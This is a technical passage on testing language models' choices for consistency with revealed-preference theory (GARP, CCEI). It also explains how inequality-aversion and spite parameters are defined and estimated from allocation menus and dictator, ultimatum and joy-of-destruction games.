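| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
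| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The two larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every format. Presenting the options as a list, which had made GPT-3.5 less consistent, made no significant difference to them. Both small models became less consistent under each change, and on the risk task Qwen fell from 0.980 to 0.739 when it had to answer all 25 rounds at once. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had no effect on any of the four models. Including an example affected consistency on payoffs to self and other but not on risk, and Qwen became less consistent as the hypothetical stakes in the prompt rose.

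Format can therefore matter much more for a small model than for a large one, which it may hardly affect. None of these variations reversed the wording of the exchange rates, a change that had damaged GPT-3.5's choices for self and other the most, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would have kept their scores under it.

The design also lets a model see its earlier answers, so it could stay consistent by imitating them. Running each round in a fresh conversation would be a stricter test of whether the model applies the same ranking to each choice or builds one as it goes along.

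The main results also report the CCEI without any measure of how the choices responded to prices, so a fixed rule could explain the scores. In a separate dictator game with 100 dollars to divide, GPT-4o gave away exactly 50 dollars in all 100 runs. Always splitting the money evenly in the budget tasks would give a perfect CCEI.

Wang and colleagues add what they call a Turing test. They repeatedly drew one CCEI score from a model's runs and one from the people in the 2023 study, then asked which was more likely to come from the human distribution. All four models passed, and simulated random choosers failed. The CCEI measures only how consistent choices are, so this test could not distinguish a model that always kept everything from a person who always split equally.

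### Roles and expertise

Wang and colleagues also gave the models 14 personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. In 112 comparisons with the baseline, across four models and two kinds of choice, no persona changed the mean CCEI significantly. This matches the 2023 result for GPT-3.5.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) compared GPT with agents that acted as specialists, such as biotechnology experts and economists, in tasks modeled on the 2023 study. According to Andrews, these roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Wang and colleagues, whose personas included occupations and whose prompts described each job's typical tasks. Differences in the models or prompts could explain the conflict. Wen presents the work as an extension of findings on budget allocation and risk, so it is weaker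 evidence about payoffs to others than the four-model study, which tested them directly.

A role may change what the model chooses even if it doesn't change the CCEI. The same personas that had no effect on consistency in the budget tasks significantly changed the models' decisions in 35.7 percent of comparisons in a set of economic games, which included dividing money with another player. GARP compares choices within a run, so a model that is generous in one role and selfish in another can pass in both. One set of parameters may therefore not fit every role, even if the model scores high in each.

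### Five moral questions instead of two payoffs

A budget line between two payoffs is about the simplest case that GARP covers. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, built a richer one. In October 2024, 39 models rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. The statements said that it is morally acceptable to:

- withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm;
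- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient;
- use personal data without consent for the benefit of society;
- accept some risk to a few people to save many;
- restrict individual autonomy for the general welfare.

None of them involves a payoff to the model or to another player, so the study is evidence about consistency in general and not about giving or spite.

To make GARP apply, Seror attached prices to the answers. In one round, for example, the available answers might be those for which

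2 × q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12

where q₁ to q₅ are the ratings of the five statements. Answering 2 to everything satisfies this, and so does (5, 2, 0, 0, 0). A point more agreement with the first statement costs two points of agreement elsewhere. The best answer to a moral question isn't necessarily the highest one, so in other rounds some or all of the scales run downward from 5. There are 32 combinations of directions and five price lists, which makes 160 rounds, plus one opening round in which the model could answer freely.

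In each round, the model chose by number from 100 valid answers drawn at random. Seror used this format because models often made arithmetic mistakes when they had to construct an answer that fitted the constraint. Several models replied "Option 1" in every round, which amounted to choosing at random because the order of the options changed each time. A reply from one Mistral model described the choice as "just a random selection".

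A model with consistent preferences can violate GARP in this format if its preferred allocation is not on the list, so a fixed CCEI threshold such as 0.95 would make little sense. Seror instead used a variant of Cherchye and colleagues' statistical test, whose null hypothesis is random behavior. For each model, Seror generated 1,000 sets of random choices from the lists the model had seen. The model passed at the 5 percent level if no more than 5 percent of those sets had a CCEI at least as high as its own.

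Two models passed at the 1 percent level, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Another five passed at 5 percent and two more at 10 percent. The other 30 of the 39 models did not pass at any of these levels. If every model had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5 percent level, so seven is more than chance would produce, but not overwhelmingly more. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that had answered 0 to all five statements when it was free to choose its answers.

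A model could pass without being very consistent, as the lowest CCEI among the seven was 0.333. Seror regards such scores as a lower bound on a model's consistency because of the restricted lists. The fitted functions for the seven models put their ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A habit of picking moderate answers could produce part of this consistency even if the models did not weigh the moral questions against each other.

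Scores near 1 on two payoffs therefore may not hold in richer settings. The gap between 0.99 and 0.33 does not isolate the effect of adding dimensions, because Seror's test also used long lists, many more rounds, different models and a different subject. Chen and colleagues name the two-good setting as a limitation of their study, and Andrews suggests that GARP could be a more demanding test of language models in richer settings, where data from them are far cheaper to collect than data from people.

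More payoffs would make some inconsistencies easier to detect, but they would not expose every simple rule. A model that divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates will still pass the consistency test with three or five people. Rewording the prices would be a better test of that rule, because a model that copies numbers from the prompt will then copy different numbers.

### A test that needs no answer key

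Testing a language model against GARP compares its choices only with each other, so unlike most evaluations it needs no correct answers or human ratings. Andrews, in a paper revised in August 2026, therefore proposes using the penalty of 1 minus the CCEI as an evaluation score as well as a training signal. A program would generate the budgets and present them to the model along with a role. The choices could concern groceries, retirement savings, the use of time, payoffs to other people, or many other subjects.

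By Afriat's theorem, a model that passes the test can't fail any further test of whether a utility function explains the same choices. Passing a list of separate rationality checks doesn't guarantee this. Andrews also suggests using a second model to search for budgets on which the first is likely to make inconsistent choices.

The part of Andrews's proposal most relevant to allocation choices is to describe the same formal problem in several ways and count any contradiction between the answers as a violation. The 2023 study scored each wording separately, which can miss a model that is consistent under each wording but follows different rules. Suppose that a model always keeps everything under one wording and always gives away half its points under another. Each set of answers has a CCEI of 1. If the model takes (80, 0) at prices of (1.25, 1) under the selfish wording and (50, 25) at prices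 of (1, 2) under the generous one, each choice costs 100 points. But (50, 25) would have cost only 87.5 points at the first prices, and (80, 0) only 80 at the second. Pooled, the two choices contradict each other and have a CCEI of 0.875.

Andrews thinks pooling across roles would be a mistake, because a consistent agent may reasonably choose differently on behalf of different people. The test therefore keeps the role the same within each batch.

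Andrews reports no experiments. The closest evidence the paper cites is from Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), who trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP and found that this improved its predictions of what consumers buy. Their model forecast numerical series, not text, and predicted other people's choices. Whether a penalty for inconsistency would make a language model's own allocations more coherent, or only teach it a fixed split, remains untested.

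### The models of 2026

No published GARP or CCEI test appears to cover a frontier model released in 2026. The newest models in the budget studies are the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Related research offers some indirect evidence, but none of it is about payoffs to others.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, covering 20 models up to OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Each model chose between pairs of tasks and had to carry out the one it picked. The study measured coherence by how often a model's choices among three options formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). Cycles were rarer in models with greater general capability. The cycle measure tests transitivity without prices, and the options were questions to answer and work to do.

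Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on financial risk and found perfect or near-perfect transitivity, although an option's position in the list could shift the value a model placed on it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested the standard axioms of choice under risk. According to Andrews, it found widespread violations, which became much less common when models spent more tokens on reasoning. These results make it likely that a current model with enough tokens for reasoning would score close to 1 on two-payoff budget lines in the usual wording. There is less reason to expect that it would make the same choices if the budgets were reworded, since the models that ranked assets consistently in Buchanan and Foster's study were also sensitive to how the options were laid out.

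Some newer methods of training on human preferences drop the assumption that those preferences fit a single consistent ranking. According to Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), no study has yet tested whether models trained this way satisfy GARP. Rawat describes existing results as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain, and recommends using them to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

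## The two utility functions and how they are fitted

If a chooser's answers are consistent, some utility function explains them, but consistency doesn't show how much weight that function gives to the other person's payoff. To measure this, economists choose a formula in advance and find the parameter values that best reproduce the choices. The CES function that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5 can't give a negative weight to the other person's payoff, but Fehr and Schmidt's formula and Charness and Rabin's can if the researcher allows it.

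### Fehr and Schmidt's function

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt looked for one simple model that would explain why people share in some experiments and behave selfishly in others. For two people, their function is

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

The expression max(x, 0) equals x if x is positive and zero if it isn't, so at most one penalty applies. Alpha measures how much the chooser dislikes being behind, and beta how much it dislikes being ahead. A chooser with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.3 scores (10, 5) at 8.5, because it subtracts 0.3 for each of the 5 points it is ahead. It scores (5, 10) at 2.5 and (7, 7) at 7. With more than two people, the function averages the penalties over the others.

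Fehr and Schmidt assumed that beta is no greater than alpha, because people who ranked payoffs in an earlier study minded being behind more than being ahead. They also assumed that beta is below 1. A chooser who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player when beta is 0.5. When beta is 1, it would be willing to throw the dollar away just to narrow its lead, which they found implausible. They set no upper limit on alpha. A chooser who is behind will give up a dollar if this lowers the other's payoff by more than (1 + α)/α dollars, or 1.25 dollars when alpha is 4, and some people in bargaining experiments behave like that.

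The third restriction is that beta is not negative, which excludes anyone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt wrote that such people "clearly exist", but left them out because including them would have had almost no effect on the outcomes of the games they were analyzing. One was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who gets a low offer is behind, so only alpha affects the decision. A proposer who knows the lowest offer the responder will accept makes that offer, whether beta is zero or negative. In a game where players contribute to a common pot, everyone whose beta is low enough contributes nothing, so a negative beta leads to the same choice as a beta of zero.

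They found one exception, in a version of the common-pot game where players can give up points to punish one another. A player with a sufficiently negative beta would punish even those who had contributed. With four players, if each point of punishment takes half a point from the punisher, beta would have to be −3 or lower, which they considered implausible. If it takes a fifth of a point, a beta of −0.75 would be low enough.

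This is a good reason to leave spite out of a theory of those games. It is also a reason not to measure beta with them, because the choices are the same whether beta is zero or negative.

### Charness and Rabin's function

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, put a weight directly on the other's payoff. Without reciprocity, their function is

U = (1 − ρ) × own + ρ × other, when ahead

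U = (1 − σ) × own + σ × other, when behind

When the payoffs are equal, both lines give the chooser's own payoff. Rearranging Fehr and Schmidt's function produces the same two lines. When the chooser is ahead, only the beta penalty applies:

own − β × (own − other) = (1 − β) × own + β × other

so rho equals beta. When it is behind, only the alpha penalty applies:

own − α × (other − own) = (1 + α) × own − α × other

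so sigma equals minus alpha. The chooser with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.3 therefore has a rho of 0.3 and a sigma of −0.5, and it scores (5, 10) at 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, as before. The two functions rank every pair of payoffs identically. They differ in the values their creators allowed and in Charness and Rabin's third term, which covers reciprocity. With that term, the weight on the other's payoff is

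ρ × r + σ × s + θ × q

and the weight on the chooser's own payoff is 1 minus this amount. Here *r* is 1 when the chooser is ahead and 0 otherwise, and *s* is 1 when it is behind and 0 otherwise. If the other person has misbehaved, *q* is −1, and it is 0 if not. A positive theta therefore lowers the weight on the payoff of someone who has acted selfishly at the expense of the common good.

Charness and Rabin included this term because people choose differently from the same menu after different histories. In Barcelona, 48 percent of participants gave up 25 points to turn (400, 400) into (375, 750). When the other player had first turned down (550, 550) for both of them in the hope of getting the 750, only 7 percent did so. In their estimates, misbehavior lowers the weight by about 0.11, from 0.42 to 0.31 when the chooser is ahead and from 0.02 to −0.09 when it is behind. (Their table of estimates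 prints theta as −0.111, which reverses the sign convention in their own definition.)

A chooser can therefore give positive weight to most people's payoffs and negative weight to a wrongdoer's, which is the vengeful form of spite that Macé and colleagues describe. When the partner is anonymous and has done nothing, *q* is 0 and the third term disappears.

Ignoring reciprocity can distort the fitted alpha. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that their function does not explain why alpha is positive, and that people who want to punish a bad intention behave as if they disliked being behind. Charness and Rabin objected that in earlier experiments, people could lower someone's payoff mainly when that person had just treated them badly. In their own experiment, none of 36 participants chose (0, 0) over (200, 800) when the other player had made no move. When that player had turned down an equal split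 to give them this choice, 6 of 58 did. An alpha fitted to rejected offers may therefore partly reflect theta.

### Which values amount to spite

Charness and Rabin sorted the possible values of rho and sigma into regions that correspond to familiar motives.

| Region | rho (= beta) | sigma (= −alpha) | What the chooser will pay for, if it is cheap enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
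| Inequality-averse | Between 0 and 1 | Below 0 | Raising the other's payoff when ahead, lowering it when behind |
| Welfare-maximizing | At least sigma, at most 1 | Above 0 | Raising the other's payoff in either position |
| Competitive | 0 or below | No greater than rho | Lowering the other's payoff when behind and, if rho is below 0, when ahead |

Spite is the part of the competitive region where rho is below zero. A negative sigma alone does not show spite, because inequality-averse choosers have one too. The table leaves out choosers with a negative rho and a positive sigma, who would harm people who have less than they do and help people who have more. They would also meet the test of harming someone while already ahead, but Charness and Rabin mention such preferences only in a footnote.

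Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions allow only the selfish point and inequality-averse choosers whose beta is no greater than their alpha. They rule out spite and also welfare-maximizers, whose positive sigma means a negative alpha. Beta would then have to be negative too, which the restrictions forbid.

Papers label the same values of rho differently. In a review of such functions, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) use "inequality aversion" only for a rho above one half, where a chooser who is ahead would give the other person money one for one. Charness and Rabin set the threshold at zero. A chooser with a rho of 0.3 is therefore inequality-averse only by Charness and Rabin's definition. When ahead, it would give up a dollar for the other person to gain three, but not for the other person to gain one.

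Rho is also on a different scale from *w*, the weight in the formula own + w × other. Dividing the line for a chooser who is ahead by 1 − ρ gives

w = ρ / (1 − ρ)

so a rho of −0.5 corresponds to a *w* of −1/3. However negative rho becomes, *w* stays above −1. A spiteful chooser in Charness and Rabin's function will never give up a point to take away only one from the other person.

Using a single *w* for both positions is the special case where rho equals sigma. Capraro and colleagues call people with a negative *w* spiteful, but they also explain why economists found one fixed weight inadequate. The rate at which responders rejected offers in ultimatum games implied a distribution of spite in the population, and proposers facing that distribution should have offered substantially more than they did.

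### From utility to probability

A utility function alone predicts the same answer every time. To allow for answers that vary, economists combine it with a random-utility model, most often the logit. For a menu of two options, the probability of taking the second is

P(second) = exp(precision × U₂) / [exp(precision × U₁) + exp(precision × U₂)]

The probability of choosing an option depends only on the difference between the two utilities multiplied by the choice precision. At a precision of zero, the chooser is equally likely to take either option, and at a very high precision it almost always takes the one with the higher utility. For longer menus, the denominator has one term per option.

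Suppose that the precision is 1 per payoff unit, and the menu offers (10, 10) or (9, 4). The first option leaves no gap, so its utility is 10. The second puts the chooser 5 ahead and has a utility of 9 − 5β. The second is better only if 9 − 5β is greater than 10, which means that beta is below −0.2. With a beta of −0.5, its utility is 11.5, and the chooser takes it with probability

exp(1.5) / (1 + exp(1.5)) = 0.82

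With a beta of 0.3 the utility is 7.5 and the probability is 0.08.

Now suppose the chooser is behind and must choose between (5, 10) and (4, 6). The utilities are 5 − 5α and 4 − 2α, so the chooser prefers the second option if α exceeds 1/3. Choosing it gives up one point to lower the other's payoff by four, which looks spiteful but also shrinks the gap from 5 to 2. The table gives the probability of the harmful option for four choosers, all with a precision of 1.

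| Chooser | rho | sigma | Takes (9, 4) over (10, 10) | Takes (4, 6) over (5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Welfare-maximizing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Spiteful | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

A researcher can't distinguish the inequality-averse chooser from the spiteful one using the second menu, however many times they present it. The first menu separates the two easily, but the selfish chooser still takes its harmful option 27 percent of the time by mistake, so a moderate share of harmful choices is not evidence of spite.

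Precision has units, unlike alpha and beta. If payoffs are measured in cents instead of dollars, the same behavior gives a precision a hundred times smaller, so precisions from different studies can be compared only after they are converted to the same units. For language models, precision also depends on the temperature. If a model must answer with one token, and the difference between its scores for the two answers is proportional to the difference in their utilities, halving the temperature doubles the precision and leaves alpha and beta unchanged.

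### Finding the best-fitting values

One menu can't determine both beta and the precision. A model that takes (9, 4) over (10, 10) in 82 percent of replies could have a beta of −0.5 and a precision of 1, or a beta of −0.35 and a precision of 2, because 1 × (−1 + 5 × 0.5) and 2 × (−1 + 5 × 0.35) both equal 1.5. A second menu with a different trade-off can distinguish the two pairs of values. If the choice is between (10, 10) and (8, 4), the first pair predicts that the model will take (8, 4) half the time, and the second predicts 23 percent.

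Maximum likelihood extends this reasoning to any number of menus. For each candidate set of parameters, the researcher computes the probability of every observed choice and adds up the logarithms. If the model took the second option *k* times out of *n* in a given menu, that menu contributes

k × ln P(second) + (n − k) × ln(1 − P(second))

The estimates are the parameter values that maximize the total log-likelihood. If a model took (9, 4) in 82 of 100 replies and (8, 4) in 50 of another 100, the estimates are a beta of −0.50 and a precision of 1.01, with a log-likelihood of −116.5.

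The log-likelihood can also be used to test simpler explanations. If beta is fixed at zero, the best fit to these replies has a precision of zero and a log-likelihood of −138.6. The standard test doubles the difference between the two log-likelihoods and compares it with a threshold, which is 3.84 for one restriction at the 5 percent level. Here the doubled difference is about 44, so selfishness with errors explains the replies much less well than spite does.

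Researchers often estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a new set of replies from the actual ones, with replacement, so some replies appear more than once and others not at all, and then refit the formula. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and report the standard deviation of the estimates, which would be about 0.05 for beta in the example. If a model answered several questions in one conversation, the researcher should draw whole conversations, because answers within a conversation may depend on each other. The bootstrap measures only how much the estimates would vary if the researcher collected new sets of replies to the same prompts. It doesn't show whether a different wording would change beta or whether the formula is wrong.

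Charness and Rabin fitted their function this way to 903 choices by participants in two-player games. Treating everyone as selfish gave a log-likelihood of −593.4. Allowing rho and sigma to vary raised it to −527.7, with a rho of 0.423, a sigma of −0.014 and a precision of 0.014 per unit of experimental money, or about 1.4 per dollar at the Berkeley exchange rate. Putting these values into the logit formula gives forecasts for individual menus, which can be compared with participants' choices.

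| Menu (own, other) | Forecast share taking the second option | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| (800, 0) or (400, 400) | 30% | 22% |
| (700, 200) or (600, 600) | 83% | 73% |
| (600, 300) or (500, 700) | 58% | 33% |

The fitted function gets the order right but overstates generosity in all three menus, most of all in the last, where the sacrifice puts the chooser behind. It uses one pair of weights for a whole population. Charness and Rabin cautioned that the noise in the formula is only a crude substitute for differences between people, and that their values depended on which games they had chosen. They didn't estimate weights for each person because the participants had made too few choices. Language models can make many more choices, so there is less reason to pool different models or prompts into one estimate that may describe none of them.

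### What a dictator game can identify

The most common way to study giving is the plain dictator game. Suppose that the dictator has 10 dollars to divide and gives away *g*, up to half. The payoffs are (10 − g, g), the gap is 10 − 2g, and Fehr and Schmidt's function becomes

U = (10 − g) − β × (10 − 2g) = 10 × (1 − β) − (1 − 2β) × g

Utility is a straight line in *g* up to an even split, so the best gift is either nothing or half. The dictator gives half if beta is above 0.5, because each dollar given then raises utility, and nothing if beta is below 0.5. Only a welfare-maximizer with an unusually high sigma would give more than half, because that puts the dictator behind.

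Giving away a dollar lowers a dictator's utility by 0.4 if beta is 0.3 and by 2 if beta is −0.5. Both dictators therefore keep all 10 dollars in this game, even though the first would give up a dollar to raise the other player's payoff by three and the second would pay to lower that payoff.

Human dictators often give an amount between nothing and half. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20 percent gave nothing, 60 percent gave something but less than half, and 20 percent gave half. They conceded that these results refute the prediction, and suggested replacing the straight-line penalty for being ahead with one that grows faster as the gap widens. For example, a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the gap makes it best to keep 7.50 dollars and give 2.50. In the linear version, a gift of 2.50 can only be explained as error.

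Errors might seem to help, because a dictator who loses 2 per dollar given should slip less often than one who loses 0.4. But the precision is unknown too. A beta of 0.3 with a precision of 5 and a beta of −0.5 with a precision of 1 imply exactly the same probabilities for every gift up to half, since 0.4 × 5 equals 2 × 1. Gifts above half don't settle the matter, because alpha can adjust. If alpha is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, the probabilities match for those gifts as well. The full distribution of gifts determines only two quantities:

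precision × (0.5 − β) and precision × (0.5 + α)

Two quantities can't determine three parameters. If alpha is above −0.5, a plain dictator game shows only whether beta is above or below 0.5.

Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's function to language models' dictator offers by maximum likelihood, with a logit model and bootstrap errors. They swapped Fehr and Schmidt's letters, so alpha is the dislike of being ahead and beta the dislike of being behind. They measured payoffs as shares of the pot, treated each offer as a choice among tenths of it, and estimated alpha, beta and a noise term that is the reciprocal of precision. By the argument above, many other values fit the same offers as well as their estimates do. Small bootstrap errors would not rule this out, since a program that starts each refit from the same values may keep stopping near the same point.

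The ultimatum game identifies alpha better, at least in principle. If a responder accepts only offers above a share *s* of the pot, then alpha equals s/(1 − 2s), so a threshold of 0.2 implies an alpha of 1/3 and a threshold of 0.3 implies 0.75. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) had language models play both roles and computed alpha and beta directly from their behavior, without a random-utility model. They reported an extremely large alpha for Llama 2 13B, which rejected every offer. But no value of alpha makes a responder reject half of the pot, because an equal split has no inequality to penalize and is worth more than nothing. A model that rejects an equal split is not following the function and may not have understood the game.

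Offers in the ultimatum game are a poor guide to beta. A proposer may offer half out of fairness or because a lower offer might be refused. If it knows the responder's threshold, it will make the same offer with a beta of 0.4, 0 or −0.5. If it is unsure of the threshold, beta can affect the offer, but Fehr and Schmidt note that the direction is ambiguous. To identify a negative beta, a menu must let a chooser who is level or ahead give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's, as in the choice between (10, 10) and (9, 4).

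### When the answers never vary

If a model splits the money equally in every dictator game, any beta above 0.5 explains its choices, and for each such value a higher precision fits a little better. The log-likelihood therefore keeps rising toward zero as precision increases, without reaching a maximum. A fitting program may still print an estimate, but that number depends on the program's starting values and stopping rule.

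The same happens if a model always gives nothing, except that beta is below 0.5. Google's Gemma 3 did this in an experiment by Cook and colleagues, who reported no estimates for it and surmised that its inequality aversion was quite low. Its offers show only that beta is below 0.5. A beta of 0.4, which would make a model considerably generous if giving cost it little, fits them as well as a beta of zero or −2.

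If a model always gives the same answer to a question, repeating the question doesn't narrow the range of possible parameter values. The bootstrap doesn't help either, because every resample of identical answers is identical, and the standard error is zero even though the parameter could lie almost anywhere. New menus can narrow the range, even if the model answers each of them the same way every time. A chooser that always takes (9, 4) over (10, 10) must have a beta below −0.2. If it always takes (10, 10) over (9, 6), its beta must be above −1/3. Together these choices put beta between −1/3 and −0.2, with no need to estimate precision.

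### Parameters that cannot be negative

Cook and colleagues estimated the logarithms of their parameters. This is common practice because it lets a program search over all numbers without trying values that the researcher has ruled out. Converting the logarithms back always gives a positive alpha and a positive beta. The method therefore rules out spite whatever the model answers, as Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions do.

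How much the fit suffers when beta can't be negative depends on the menus. The restriction has no visible effect in a dictator game, because a spiteful chooser and a mildly generous one both keep everything, and the program returns some positive beta below 0.5. The fit is worse on menus that can expose spite, as with the model that chose (9, 4) in 82 of 100 replies and (8, 4) in 50. Without a negative beta, these harmful options always have lower utility than (10, 10), so the formula can only treat choosing them as error. The best fit is then a precision of zero, and the researcher would report that the model was choosing at random, when it clearly disliked the other's payoff and gave up some of its own to reduce it.

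Taking the logarithm of alpha similarly excludes anyone who would give up points to help a person who already has more, although about half of Charness and Rabin's participants did this when they chose (375, 750) over (400, 400).

Charness and Rabin did not constrain the signs of rho and sigma. In one fit, they set rho to zero and let only sigma vary, to represent an earlier theory in which people dislike being behind. The theory required a negative sigma, but the estimate was +0.118. It was only marginally significant, and they attributed its positive sign to having fixed rho at zero. If they had estimated the logarithm of alpha, sigma could not have come out positive, and they would not have seen this conflict with the theory.

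## Choices that can reveal spite

The usual GARP test doesn't detect spite because a spiteful chooser and a selfish one would both keep everything on a downward-sloping budget line. Fisman and colleagues classified 20 of their 76 Berkeley students as perfectly selfish because those students kept everything, but some of the 20 may have been spiteful.

Inequality aversion can go undetected in the same way. *Direct Tests* analyzes an experiment in which the dictator chooses among points from (10, 10) to (0, 40). Each dollar the dictator gives away adds three to the other player's payoff but leaves the dictator with less than the other player. Selfish, inequality-averse and spiteful dictators all stay at (10, 10).

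### Lines that slope upward

The simplest menu in which a chooser must give something up to lower the other's payoff ties the two payoffs together, so that the other gets k units for each unit the chooser takes. Say that the chooser's utility is own − g × other, where g is the earlier weight *w* with its sign reversed. Each unit taken then adds

1 − g × k

to its utility. If g is below 1/k, the chooser takes as much as it can, and if g is above 1/k, it takes nothing. Varying k brackets g. A chooser that takes everything at k = 2 and nothing at k = 5 has a g between 0.2 and 0.5.

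On a graph of the two payoffs, this menu is a line that slopes upward from (0, 0). Lines from that point can't isolate spite. If k is above 1, the chooser is behind at every point past (0, 0), and an envious chooser also takes nothing once k exceeds 1 + 1/α, which is 3 when α is 0.5. If k is below 1, the chooser is ahead, but it would take nothing only if g were above 1, which the Charness-Rabin function doesn't allow.

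Giving the chooser a head start solves both problems. In the table below, the chooser has 20 points whatever it does and can gain a few more, while the other party starts at zero and can get up to 10.

| Other's gain per point taken | Menu runs from | to | Takes nothing if g is above | Same threshold as a beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (20, 0) | (25, 10) | 0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | (20, 0) | (22, 10) | 0.2 | −0.25 |
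| 10 | (20, 0) | (21, 10) | 0.1 | −0.11 |

The chooser is ahead at every point, so alpha doesn't affect its choices. An inequality-averse chooser takes the full amount in each row, because this raises its payoff and narrows its lead. Only a spiteful chooser stays at (20, 0).

The GARP test needs one more change, because it assumes that the chooser wants more of whatever is on each axis. The experimenter can replace the other's payoff with the payoff withheld, which is 10 minus what the other gets, and count the chooser's own payoff as a gain above 20. The second row of the table then becomes

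5 × gain + withheld = 10

This is an ordinary budget line with a budget of 10. Each point gained uses 5 units of the budget, and each point withheld uses 1.

Choices on the three lines in the table can't contradict one another, because the lines meet only at the point with no gain and 10 points withheld. To make lines cross elsewhere, the experimenter also has to vary the other's starting payoff. A line from (20, 2) to (24, 10), for example, gives 2 × gain + withheld = 8. Suppose a chooser takes (22, 10) on the line with a price of 5, declining to give up 2 points to lower the other's payoff by 10. On the new line it takes (20, 2), giving up 4 points to lower that payoff by 8. The first choice would have used only 4 of the 8 points available on the new line, and the second only 8 of the 10 on the old one, so the two choices contradict each other, with a CCEI of 0.80.

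The relabeled test can detect spite but not kindness, because a kind chooser takes the full amount on every upward-sloping line, just as a selfish one does. An experimenter therefore needs downward-sloping lines to measure kindness and upward-sloping lines to measure spite.

### Instruments from experiments with people

Andreoni and Miller gave the 34 students in their last session five upward-sloping budget lines. Each line fixed how many tokens the student and a stranger held, and the student chose what each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. When the student held 10 tokens and the stranger held 130, a value of 10 cents paid the student $1 and the stranger $13, and a value of 0 left both with nothing.

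| Tokens (own, other) | Students who chose less than 10 cents | g needed to choose 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (130, 10) | 1 | 13 |
| (110, 20) | 3 | 5.5 |
| (50, 50) | 2 | 1 |
| (20, 110) | 8 | 0.18 |
| (10, 130) | 7 | 0.08 |

Eight students, or 23 percent, made all of these reductions, mostly when they were behind. Envy explains this pattern as well as spite does. The lines that put students ahead were a weak test for spite, since students would have had to give up 5.50 or 13 dollars to lower the stranger's payoff by one dollar. A linear formula also predicts that students choose either 0 or 10 cents, but only one student ever chose 0. Those who reduced the value chose 6.4 cents on average on the fourth line and 5 cents on the fifth. Andreoni and Miller also ran a revealed preference test that allows for a dislike of the other person's payoff, and four of the eight students passed it.

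In a second experiment at Berkeley, people could reduce another person's payoff without reducing their own. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, had 58 people choose from 50 step-shaped sets of payoffs. Such a set might contain every point at or below (80, 30) and every point at or below (40, 70), where the first number is the chooser's payoff. A selfish person takes 80 and doesn't care whether the other gets 0, 30 or something in between. A spiteful person takes (80, 0), and someone who puts themselves first but wishes the other well takes (80, 30).

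After excluding five participants who often chose points that were worse for both people, Fisman and colleagues analyzed 2,636 choices. In 1,822 of them, the chooser took the most for themselves and left the other person as much as that allowed. In 215, or 8 percent, the chooser took the most and left the other person nothing. Repeating the choice 50 times helped to separate spite from indifference. Three people left the other person nothing consistently enough for Fisman and colleagues to call them competitive, while another seven always or nearly always took the most for themselves but set the other person's payoff apparently at random. The three didn't have to give up anything to do this harm, so the experiment can't show what they would have given up to do it.

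Rudolf Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test measures spite. The chooser works through two lists of paired options, in which one option is always an equal split. In the first list, the unequal option puts the chooser ahead, and the chooser's own payoff in it rises from row to row. For example, the rows could compare (10, 10) with (8, 4), then (9, 4), (10, 4) and (11, 4). The row where the chooser switches to the unequal option gives a range for beta. Someone who turns down (8, 4) but accepts (9, 4) has a beta between −0.5 and −0.2. The second list puts the chooser behind and gives a range for alpha. Someone who turns down (11, 16) but accepts (12, 16) has an alpha between 0.2 and 0.5. Unlike an envious chooser, a spiteful chooser will accept less than the equal split in the first list to get ahead.

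Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review the joy-of-destruction game, in which two anonymous people with equal endowments decide at the same time whether to destroy some of each other's money, though neither gains by it. In the original version, by Abbink and Sadrieh, destroying was free. The destruction rate was 8.5 percent when victims could tell what had happened, and nearly 40 percent when a random draw might also have destroyed the money. In a later one-shot version, destroyers paid a fifth of the damage they did, and the rates in the same two conditions were 10 and 25.8 percent. In the related money-burning games, endowments can be unequal, so inequality aversion can also explain the damage.

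If two players start equal and one gives up 1 to destroy 5 of the other's money, that choice requires a beta below −0.25 if the destroyer expects to keep their own money. A destroyer who expects to lose 5 to the other player expects to end up 5 behind, and paying 1 cuts that gap to 1, so an alpha above 0.25 is enough to explain the choice. In the version with the random draw, 56 percent of the destroyers expected the other player to destroy their money, so their choices don't require a beta below −0.25.

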